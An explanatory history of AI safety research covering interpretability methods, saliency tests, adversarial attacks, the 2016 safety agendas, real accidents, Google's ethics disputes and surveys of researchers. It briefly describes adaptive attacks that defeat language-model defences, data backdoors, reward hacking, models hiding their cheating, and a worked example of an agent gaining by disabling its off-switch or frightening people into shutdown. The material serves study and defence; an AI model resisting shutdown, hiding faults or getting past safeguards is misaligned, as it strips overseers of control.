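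To find out whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures. The researcher runs both sets through the network, records the outputs of all the units in one layer, and trains a linear classifier on those outputs to separate the two sets. The concept vector for "striped" is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing from the random pictures towards the striped ones.

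Next comes a calculation for each photograph of a zebra. If the layer's outputs moved slightly in the "striped" direction, would the network's score for "zebra" go up or down? Suppose the layer has only two units and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). For one photograph, the zebra score would rise by 2 for each unit of increase in the first output and fall by 1 for each unit of increase in the second. The effect of more "stripes" is

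0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4

This is positive, so stripes count in favour of "zebra" in that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive result. If 80 out of 100 are positive, the score is 0.8.

Even a meaningless collection of pictures produces a vector. Kim and her co-authors therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and rejected a concept unless its scores consistently differed from 0.5.

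In two widely used image classifiers, red mattered to the label "fire engine", stripes to "zebra" and Siberian huskies to "dogsled", although nobody had trained the classifiers to label things red or striped. The vectors also revealed associations that the classifiers' designers might not want. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first. The team then applied the method to a network that diagnosed diabetic retinopathy and compared its use of medical signs with a specialist's knowledge.

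The TCAV score counts only whether an effect is positive, so a slight influence on every zebra scores higher than a strong influence on half of them. A bigger limitation is that people can test only the concepts they think of. For example, someone would have to suspect that a skin-cancer network relied on surgeons' ink before TCAV could reveal it.

### Explanations that ignored the network

Saliency maps, a more common kind of explanation, highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to the network's answer. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for "dog". Other methods process this information further to make the maps clearer. A map that outlines the dog can look convincing even though a program that only finds edges would outline it too.

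Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test for this. Gilmer, Goodfellow and Been Kim were among the co-authors. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so an explanation of its answers ought to depend on them. Take the model

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

The explanation is (3, 1) because the first input matters three times as much as the second. Changing the weights to −1 and 2 should change the explanation to (−1, 2), so a method that gives the same explanation for both sets of weights is not describing the model.

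The researchers tested saliency maps by randomising the weights of image classifiers and comparing the new maps with the originals. In one version, they randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, until nothing the network had learned remained. In another, they randomised one layer and left the others alone. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that there was no real connection between pictures and labels to explain.

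The simple gradient map changed when the weights did. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps for a network with random weights in its upper layers as for the trained one. Both methods make attractive, detailed pictures, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that they had also done well on other measures of quality. Someone using them to look for a fault might see a sharp outline of a dog and wrongly conclude that the network was working properly.

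A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argued that the result depended on the pictures and the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, even a random network may produce a map that outlines it, because there is nothing else to outline. The reply used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another the shape. Good maps should highlight a different object for each network. Guided Backpropagation and the simple gradient both passed this version of the test.

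The two results are compatible. The first shows that a sharp map is not evidence that a network has learned anything, and the second shows that a method may fail the original test but still point to the right object when there is a choice. Passing either test proves little about a particular map, because nobody knows the correct map for most photographs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the original tests to systems that find several objects in a picture.

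### Predicting mistakes from an atlas

Researchers can better test an explanation of a network by using it to predict something new about the network. In March 2019 Shan Carter, Olah and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published the "Activation Atlas" in Distill. They ran a million photographs through an image classifier and recorded one layer's outputs at a random position in each photograph. A program arranged these records on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, the researchers averaged the records and used feature visualisation to make a picture of the average. Together these made a large sheet of small pictures, with furry textures in one region and wheels or buildings in others.

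They could also make an atlas of the features that favoured one label over another. The atlas for "wok" and "frying pan" contained something that looked like noodles, which favoured "wok". This suggested that adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan could fool the classifier. The researchers pasted some into the corner of such pictures, and OpenAI reported that this worked 45 percent of the time. One of the features that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled the stitching on a baseball, and adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale made the classifier label it a shark.

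An automatic search produced the toaster sticker, and looking at it reveals little about why it works. A person chose the noodles based on what they thought the classifier had learned, and the test would have shown if they were wrong. The prediction is therefore stronger evidence for the atlas than its attractive pictures are, though a few striking successes do not show how often such guesses fail. It also gave interpretability a practical use in safety, since engineers could look for a false association before customers or attackers found it.

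### Both lines of research in 2025

By 2025 much of the work on adversarial examples had moved from images to language models, where an attacker tries to find words that make a model ignore its restrictions. Defences were still hard to measure. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published "The Attacker Moves Second". Carlini had worked on both the bird-or-bicycle contest and the study of noise. The team tested 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Seven years earlier, Gilmer and his co-authors had counted 18 such failures among defences for image classifiers.

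Researchers still use the saliency checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps, then randomised its weights as Adebayo and his co-authors had proposed. The maps changed a great deal, as they should.

Interpretability research has also moved to language models. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced how groups of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku led to particular answers. In one case, the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line of verse that would end with it. The researchers tested their explanations by suppressing or adding features and checking whether the answer changed as expected. They said the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

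## Disagreements about what safety research should cover

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues listed five research problems. They left out adversarial examples, interpretability, privacy, fairness, misuse and economic policy, although they supported work on all of these subjects. Some researchers who worried about far more capable machines thought the list left out the hardest problems. Others, who studied how AI affected the public, thought it overlooked the people and companies that use the technology.

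### Insuring against a machine that may never exist

The research topics that accompanied the open letter of January 2015 were much broader. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, asked how automation would affect wages, whether armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully and how the law should treat self-driving cars. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they wrote, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Lawsuits could therefore ruin a company whose cars were safer than human drivers, and a better objective function would not prevent that.

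They also wanted engineers to prove mathematically that AI systems behave well. Such a proof shows that a system meets a stated requirement whenever its surroundings meet a stated condition. For example, engineers might prove that a robot always stops within a metre on a dry floor. The proof wouldn't apply on a wet floor, where the condition is false. It also wouldn't ensure safety if the robot had to stop within half a metre to avoid hitting people, because the requirement would be wrong. Google's agenda covered both kinds of failure, as distributional shift and wrong objectives, but included little about proof. Amodei and colleagues admired the formal verification of the American aircraft collision avoidance system, but thought such proofs were often infeasible for modern machine learning.

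The long-term half of the programme dealt with machines that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Russell and his co-authors proposed research on secure "containers" for dangerous systems and on systems that would let people switch them off. A machine that redesigns itself would ideally prove that each new version was safe before switching to it, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from proving in the obvious way that another of similar power is sound.

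Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible probability of such machines was enough to justify research, much as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. They did not claim that the machines were likely. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, the average loss is $300 a year, so the owner can sensibly pay for protection without expecting a fire. Russell and colleagues also distrusted confident denials. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

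But research on a machine that nobody can yet describe may prove useless, whereas an insurer pays a known sum after a fire. If the research has only a 1 percent chance of preventing the loss, the same calculation justifies spending $3. Andrew Ng raised a similar objection when he said he saw no productive way to work on the problem. A large enough loss still justifies some spending, but the choice of research topic matters as much as the size of the danger.

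### MIRI's eight problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a new agenda on 27 July 2016, five weeks after Google's. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, said that some of their topics came from conversations with Paul Christiano, who had worked on Google's agenda too. The two lists overlap, as MIRI's own comparison shows:

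| MIRI's topic | What the system should do | Nearest problem on Google's list |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when its training data do not settle a question, and ask | Distributional shift |
| Robust human imitation | Copy how a person does a difficult task | None |
| Informed oversight | Act so that a person can judge its work | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue a state of the world, not of its sensors | Reward hacking |
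| Conservative concepts | Keep odd borderline cases out of the ideas it learns | None |
| Impact measures | Reach its goal with few side effects | Side effects |
| Mild optimization | Stop when the result is good enough | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to deceive people or gather resources | None |

Only safe exploration was on Google's list and not on MIRI's.

MIRI set a higher standard for solutions, which had to work for systems far more capable than any in existence. A remedy that depended on the system's ignorance did not qualify. This would rule out one of the remedies in the Google paper, hiding from an agent how people calculate its reward. Taylor and colleagues also wanted guarantees that after a certain time a system would make no significant mistakes. A system that makes a million decisions a day and is right 99.99 percent of the time still makes 100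 mistakes a day, and that accuracy is not enough if any one of them could be catastrophic.

Mild optimization shows how hard the extra topics were. If a designer asks a system for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 percent certainty, hoping that it will then stop, the first plan it evaluates might still be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which meets the target. Taylor's alternative, the "quantilizer", picks at random from the best 1 percent of its options. Suppose there are 10,000 plans, and the one that makes the most paper clips also wrecks a city. A system that maximises paper clips always chooses that plan, while a quantilizer chooses it once in 100 times. Choosing at random from all 10,000 would be safer still, but would probably produce few paper clips. The designer therefore needs a set of plans in which a random choice is almost harmless and the best 1 percent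 still get the work done, and nobody knew how to define such a set in general.

The off-switch is just as awkward. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20 percent chance that people will switch it off first:

leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 10 = 8

disable the switch, at a cost of 1 point: 10 − 1 = 9

An agent that earns 10 points only for completing its task has a reason to disable its off switch. If the designer also gives it 10 points for being shut down, it gains nothing by interfering, but it has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks. If a shutdown earns 11 points, the agent gains by alarming people into switching it off. Taylor and her co-authors knew of no method that solved all these problems together.

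Google's agenda mentioned the off-switch in a parenthesis, calling it an interesting problem in its own right. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) noted that DeepMind had announced research on it with Oxford about two weeks earlier. The Google and MIRI agendas differed mainly in the order of work. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), its older programme started with the least understood long-term problems, because those would need the most work, while Google's started with the long-term problems that were easiest to connect to existing systems. MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between its old and new agendas. The older one, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, had favoured problems that few people were studying and that researchers could not leave for earlier AI systems to solve.

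Amodei and his co-authors had already argued that working on practical problems helps address both short-term and long-term risks, and that researchers can test solutions only on existing systems. But a method may pass every test only because the systems tested are too weak to get around it.

In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), a talk on the new agenda, MIRI's researchers assumed that advanced AI might come soon and closely resemble existing machine learning. If so, tests on existing systems should be informative, and by 2026 reward hacking was indeed a practical nuisance. But MIRI had also warned that a system aware of a fault in its objective would have reason to conceal it. In 2026, METR had a similar worry about models learning to hide their cheating. Researchers could study the faults on the Google list early, but MIRI had explained why the visible faults might not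 be the worst.

### Later lists

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* classed a failure as a specification problem if the agent's reward differed from a hidden score measuring what people want, and as a robustness problem if the two were the same. A post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), added a third category, assurance, which means monitoring and controlling a system while it runs. This gave interpretability and off-switches a place in safety research. It also allowed for failures of specification and robustness, since people who can see what a system is doing may be able to stop it.

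By 2018, researchers were treating the rival agendas as a shared literature. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cited the work of Russell, Taylor, Amodei and their colleagues together as groundwork for the single problem of how to create agents that behave as their users intend. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collected research on the safety of human-level AI and included public policy, which Google's agenda had left to others.

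John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on the 2016 agenda, helped revise it in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper named four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Deliberate attacks were now part of the main list, while safe exploration no longer had its own heading. Large models had also created new problems. GPT-3, a language model, had learned some arithmetic without being explicitly taught, so a company could release a model without knowing what it could do. Attackers could also plant a "backdoor" in the training data, for instance to make a face recogniser open a door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

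Systemic safety concerned the institutions around a model. Nuclear weapons worked dependably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings between governments still brought the world close to catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues also described how Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. They expected most of their readers to be technical, so the research they proposed consisted of machine-learning tools for computer security and forecasting, though a forecasting tool would not have made Boeing slow down.

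They recommended several layers of protection, so that one layer could stop what another missed. If four layers each miss one hazard in ten and fail independently, only one hazard in 10,000 gets past all four. But a company in a hurry may neglect all four at once, and then the failures are not independent.

None of these lists specified whose intentions a system should follow. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) objected that one earlier agenda did not directly address systems that serve several groups of people. Andrew Critch had worked on MIRI's 2016 agenda and was concerned with human extinction, but researchers concerned with present-day harm were making a similar complaint.

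### Two crashes and a cancer adviser

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe of the AI Now Institute at New York University compared the 2016 list with real failures. For three of the five problems, they found cases that fitted the definition and asked what the definition missed. They seem to have done the work around 2020, the date of their latest references.

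Raji and Dobbe's examples of unsafe exploration were cars that companies were still improving on public roads. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The human operator Uber had put in the car to take over in such situations was looking at her phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe emphasised the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that Uber had an "inadequate safety culture".

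In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, who could have braked at any time. The NTSB listed over-reliance on automation among the causes and found that Tesla's monitoring of the driver's hands on the steering wheel did not keep him engaged.

As their example of scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records from the developers, so they trained Watson on guidelines and published studies instead. In 2018 regulators approved a highly effective drug for tumours with a certain mutation, on evidence from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed how they treated lung cancer, but Watson's advice stayed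 the same because four cases carry little weight in a system that learns from large numbers of cases.

Raji and Dobbe illustrated side effects with Netflix, which subscribers sued for exposing their viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. The harm came from how the company obtained its improvements, not from anything the recommender did. They argued that the same was true of underpaid data labellers, face photographs collected without regard for privacy and the energy that training consumes. They called for a "socio-technical" approach, which treats the software, its users and the organisations around them as one system.

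### Do the cases count against the 2016 list?

The 2016 list covered accidents caused by poor design, and its definition also included other implementation errors in machine learning. A manager's failure to supervise a driver is neither a design flaw nor an implementation error. Raji and Dobbe showed that someone who used the list as a guide to preventing deaths would have missed important causes, though they did not show that the list failed at its own task.

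The official findings also contain more about design than their account suggests. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and traced several contributing failures to Uber's safety culture. It also found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a problem that can reasonably be called distributional shift.

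The Tesla crash fits the list even better. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Pressure on the wheel is an easily measured substitute for attention, and the 2016 section on oversight was about the problems such substitutes cause.

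Watson is the weakest of the cases. Raji and Dobbe suggest that its failure to adapt to the new drug helped end the Houston project, but their source for the end of the project dates from 2017, a year before the drug's approval. The university audit they cite was a review of procurement. The example still shows how medical advice can become outdated, but it does not explain why the hospital ended the project.

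Their criticism is strongest where the agenda relied on people. Amodei and colleagues treated human judgement as expensive, and several of their remedies had the system ask a person or let a person intervene. They did not consider that the person might get bored. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 10 hours, and a driver who has to be this alert succeeds 99 percent of the time. Engineers then make the car 100 times more reliable, so it needs rescuing once every 1,000 hours, and the driver, who now hardly ever has anything to do, succeeds only half the time. The number of crashes in 1,000 hours changes from

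100 × 0.01 = 1

to

1 × 0.5 = 0.5

A hundredfold improvement in the software has only halved the number of crashes. Neither an engineer who measured only the software nor a manager who looked only at the driver would see this.

Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to fit the definitions, so the cases cannot show how often organisations, rather than designs, are to blame. But the two crashes are better evidence about real failures than a hypothetical cleaning robot, because accident investigators had examined them in detail.

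### Fairness and accountability at Google

Some Google researchers studied these wider questions. In October 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, including Raji and most of them at Google, proposed "model cards", short documents describing what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups. One sample card described a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other people, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. A buyer can learn of such a fault from a card, but the model's maker usually writes the card, and nothing obliges the buyer to act on it.

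In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles. They brought together subjects that the 2016 agenda had kept separate, with commitments to avoid unfair bias, to be accountable to people and to follow best practice in AI safety research. They also ruled out some applications, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said that it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

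Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they worked with the linguist Emily Bender and others on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper that discussed the energy used by ever larger language models, the prejudices they absorb from unchecked text, and the risk that readers will mistake fluent output for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying, and in early December her employment ended. Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who by then led Google's AI research, said that the company had accepted her resignation and that the paper had ignored relevant work, including research on more efficient models and on reducing bias.

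More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company, and "Stochastic Parrots" appeared at an academic conference the next month. Dean's objections may have been sound, since a survey that omits recent solutions can mislead, but authors normally answer such objections by revising. In 2016, Brain had encouraged Amodei and his colleagues to publish a paper about mostly hypothetical accidents, whereas "Stochastic Parrots" criticised a technology on which Google's search engine already relied. The dispute gave researchers a reason to expect more trouble over present harms than over future ones, though it does not prove that Google suppressed the paper for commercial reasons. In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors cited the paper among the policy and governance work that they considered integral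 to safe deployment.

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its principles with a version that no longer listed forbidden applications. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together, including on national security. The new text still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but its commitments were broader, so violations would be harder to identify. Google was able to drop its promise about weapons after less than seven years because it had made that promise only to itself.

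### One field or several?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a field broad enough to include most of this work. They think that treating AI safety as mainly about human extinction excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public and makes people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general. Amodei had played down human-level AI for a similar reason. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not dismiss extinction, but they want researchers to see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

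They support the argument with a review of mostly peer-reviewed research. Much of it deals with practical faults, such as errors on noisy data, and the same ideas recur in work on near and distant risks, so they doubt that the usual division between the two is useful. For example, attacks on image classifiers and agents that resist correction both raise questions about whether a system stays under control when someone or something interferes with it. They count Google Brain researchers' tests of saliency maps as safety research, under monitoring.

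The review is weaker evidence that fairness and accountability belong in the same field. Its database search found only papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search would have missed papers on discrimination that used none of these words, but it included studies of ordinary classifiers because they used the word "robust", though their authors may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they also excluded most unreviewed work, including the online forums where much of the discussion of extreme risks takes place. They leave open what "sociotechnical AI safety" means.

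Many failures are problems of both safety and fairness. A speech recogniser that fails on some accents is handling unfamiliar data badly, and it also serves some people worse than others. The Google Photos label was both an accident by the 2016 definition and a case of unfair treatment. Testing a system on each group of users would help find both kinds of fault, so separating the researchers who look for them has a drawback.

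Making a system more reliable does not address the objections of people who oppose what its owner wants it to do. For example, software that labelled vehicles more accurately would not have satisfied the employees who protested against Project Maven.

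## How many researchers changed direction, and where they went

A fairly small group of researchers did Google Brain's safety experiments. Justin Gilmer, for example, worked on at least five of the papers. A few productive people can make a subject look busier than it is, so these papers can't show whether other researchers in the field were changing their minds. Asking researchers outside the group helps to find that out.

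### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. For her first survey, she and her colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the most prestigious in machine learning, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, so it was almost over when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared on 21 June.

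The survey defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, proving properties of AI systems, policy research and research on long-term existential risks. Forty-eight percent of respondents thought society should give such research more priority, and 12 percent thought it should give less.

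Nearly half the field therefore wanted more safety research before Google's agenda could have persuaded anyone. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei and Olah's memory of a dismissive field, but another question in the survey helps to explain it. Grace and her co-authors presented an argument by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who had helped write the 2015 research priorities, that a highly advanced system might do what people asked for rather than what they wanted. Seventy percent considered this at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. A researcher could support safety research in general and still think that a colleague working on Russell's problem would do better to work on something else.

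In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Grace's group repeated its own survey in 2022 and in the autumn of 2023. The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added authors from four more conferences and journals.

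| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where respondents had published | Two conferences | The same two | Six conferences and journals |
| Replies | 352 | 524 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21 percent | 17 percent | 15 percent |
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 48 percent | 68 percent | 70 percent |

The 2016 and 2019 surveys defined safety differently, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the new wording, rather than a change of mind, might account for some of the increase. The 2019 survey defined safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Its examples were interpretability, resistance to adversarial inputs and distributional shift, and systems that follow their operators' true intentions, and they no longer included existential risk. Many researchers who had no interest in superintelligence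 already worked on robustness, and they were unlikely to think that their own subject deserved less attention.

The 2023 survey avoids this problem because it used the 2016 definition again. Half of the sample saw an extra example about reducing bias, which made no significant difference to the answers. The share who wanted more safety research was still 70 percent, only slightly higher than in 2022, so the 2019 wording can't fully explain the rise. The 2022 survey took place about 14 months before the 2023 one, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the rise happened before chatbots made AI risk a popular subject.

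The question was also about priority relative to the present, so if safety research grew between 2016 and 2023, people who wanted "more" in 2023 were asking for more of it than people who gave that answer in 2016.

None of this proves that individuals changed their minds, because each survey covered a different group of authors in a fast-growing field. Suppose half of the 2019 authors had already been publishing in 2016, and none of them had changed their view. Then 88 percent of the newcomers would have had to want more safety research for the overall share to reach 68 percent, and 88 percent seems too high. But if only a fifth had already been publishing in 2016, 73 percent of the newcomers would have been enough. A third of the 2019 respondents were still doing their doctorates, so part of the shift may have been a new generation with different views.

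People who care about safety may also be more willing to answer a survey about the future of AI. Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the 2016 agenda, discussed this possibility in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If p is the true share of researchers with some view, and those researchers are k times as likely to reply as the others, then

reported share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Christiano supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, in which case a reported 40 percent would correspond to a true share of about 20 percent. By the same calculation, if 48 percent of researchers supported safety research in both 2016 and 2023, supporters would have had to be about 2.5 times as likely as others to reply to the 2023 survey to produce the reported rise. That is possible, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version of the 2023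 survey by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

Respondents to both early surveys tended to be less established than non-respondents. In 2016, respondents averaged about 2,700 citations, compared with 4,500 for non-respondents. In 2019, 80 percent of respondents worked in universities, compared with 68 percent of non-respondents. The results are therefore better evidence about academic machine learning than about the senior staff of Google Brain.

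A fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 10 percent of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of those replies. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. These estimates do not show how respondents would answer the question about priorities, since a researcher may think a catastrophe likely but doubt that research can prevent it, or think it nearly impossible but want more research on everyday errors. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

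### How many papers?

Fewer researchers had worked on safety than wanted society to do more safety research. In a 2019 survey on the governance of AI, researchers rated their familiarity with AI safety from 0 to 4, and 15 percent chose 4, for which the questionnaire gave having worked on the topic as an example. That would be about 80 of the 524 respondents, but the survey defined safety research broadly, and the people willing to fill it in may not be typical of the field.

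Counts of papers give a much smaller share. The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research. It counted some 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and found that annual output roughly quadrupled over that period. The University of Oxford press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, about a paper calling for stronger government action, gives an estimate of 1 to 3 percent. The two estimates may share some data, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

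CSET's broad definition helps explain why there were as many as thirty thousand articles on a neglected subject. An earlier CSET study had searched for safety research in three areas: robustness, interpretability and learning what people want from their feedback. Much of the work on robustness and interpretability is ordinary machine learning by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers.

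Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a narrower definition, counting only research on developing AI systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". They found 80 such papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or between two and three a month across the three companies. They also named three subjects that companies had little incentive to study: risks from AI systems interacting with one another, systems designed to be safe from the start, and models deliberately built to misbehave so that researchers can study them.

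These definitions give very different totals for Google. *Leave no Trace*, the study of agents that learn to undo their own actions, would count as safety research under the 2019 wording because it made training more dependable. It might not count under the 2016 wording, since its main purpose was to save the labour of resetting robots. Under Delaney's definition, it would count only if a reader thought the method could help prevent a large accident. The study of nurses and eye screening in Thailand is also hard to classify, although it is one of the few Google papers that examined a deployed system failing with real patients. Model cards would count under the bias example Grace's group added in 2023, but Amodei and his co-authors had treated fairness as a separate subject.

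The papers Delaney and his colleagues counted also appeared too late to measure Google Brain in its early years. After April 2023, Google DeepMind included researchers from both Brain and DeepMind, so a higher total could reflect either laboratory's work or the size of the combined staff.

### Safety researchers without a safety team

Counting the members of safety teams would miss Google Brain altogether, because Google AI, the research division to which Brain belonged, had no "AI Safety" team. Some of the division's researchers did study robustness, security, interpretability and learning from human feedback. Catherine Olsson, an engineer on Ian Goodfellow's team at Brain, wrote a guide for programmers who wanted to enter the field, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), which listed a safety team at OpenAI and two relevant groups at DeepMind.

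Olsson knew a number of fairly junior researchers in the industry who worked on subjects like these, or on safe exploration and adversarial examples, and who cared about the long-term risks of AI but weren't on a safety team. Sometimes she learned that they shared this concern only when they recognised each other's vocabulary. She thought that someone who got a job anywhere in Brain or DeepMind could probably find a mentor and begin relevant work. Her account shows that counting only the members of safety teams gives too low a number, but she didn't say how many such colleagues she had, so the size of the undercount is unknown.

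Their silence is easy to understand if, as Amodei believed, many colleagues associated safety with malevolent machines. It also makes the researchers' publications a poor guide to their motives, because a paper on adversarial examples could look exactly the same whether the person writing it was worried about superintelligence or spam.

Olsson's career shows how hard it is to say who "turned to" safety. She told 80,000 Hours that she had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience because she found the work solitary and slow (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *PhD or programming?*). She asked Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom she knew from MIT, whether he had any jobs. She wanted to join the growing field of machine learning "just for ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". She also had friends who worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she preferred a company where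 people discussed them. At OpenAI, she was struck by how few people were thinking very seriously about the long term, which encouraged her to steer her career towards it.

She then moved to Google Brain, where she worked on adversarial examples. She considered changing every pixel slightly a useful toy problem for researchers who wanted networks to learn the concepts people intend, though she did not expect anyone to defeat a real system that way. A count of people who left Google for a laboratory with a safety team would omit her because she moved in the opposite direction.

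Olsson also objected to treating AI safety as one field. She saw it as a community of people who used the phrase for very different work, from proving theorems about decisions to collecting human judgements of a robot's backflips. The teams were tiny. Daniel Ziegler, who joined OpenAI's safety team that year and was interviewed with Olsson, said it had about six people and that a couple more would be joining.

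### Moves from Google Brain

Several of the best-known people in this history did leave Google. Their moves are on the public record, though some dates are only approximate:

| Researcher | Work at Google | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | The 2016 agenda | OpenAI in mid-2016, Anthropic in 2021 |
| Chris Olah | The 2016 agenda, interpretability | OpenAI in late 2018, Anthropic in 2021 |
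| Tom Brown | The toaster sticker | OpenAI by 2020, Anthropic in 2021 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Adversarial examples | OpenAI in 2016, back to Google in 2017, Apple in 2019 |
| Catherine Olsson | Adversarial examples | Anthropic by 2022 |
| Timnit Gebru | Ethical AI | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 |
| Margaret Mitchell | Ethical AI | Hugging Face in 2021 |
| Nicholas Carlini | Attacks on models and defences | Anthropic in 2025 |

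Amodei, Olah and Brown all worked at Google Brain and later helped found Anthropic, which became very influential. They had already studied safety at Google, so their moves are not evidence that three more researchers took it up.

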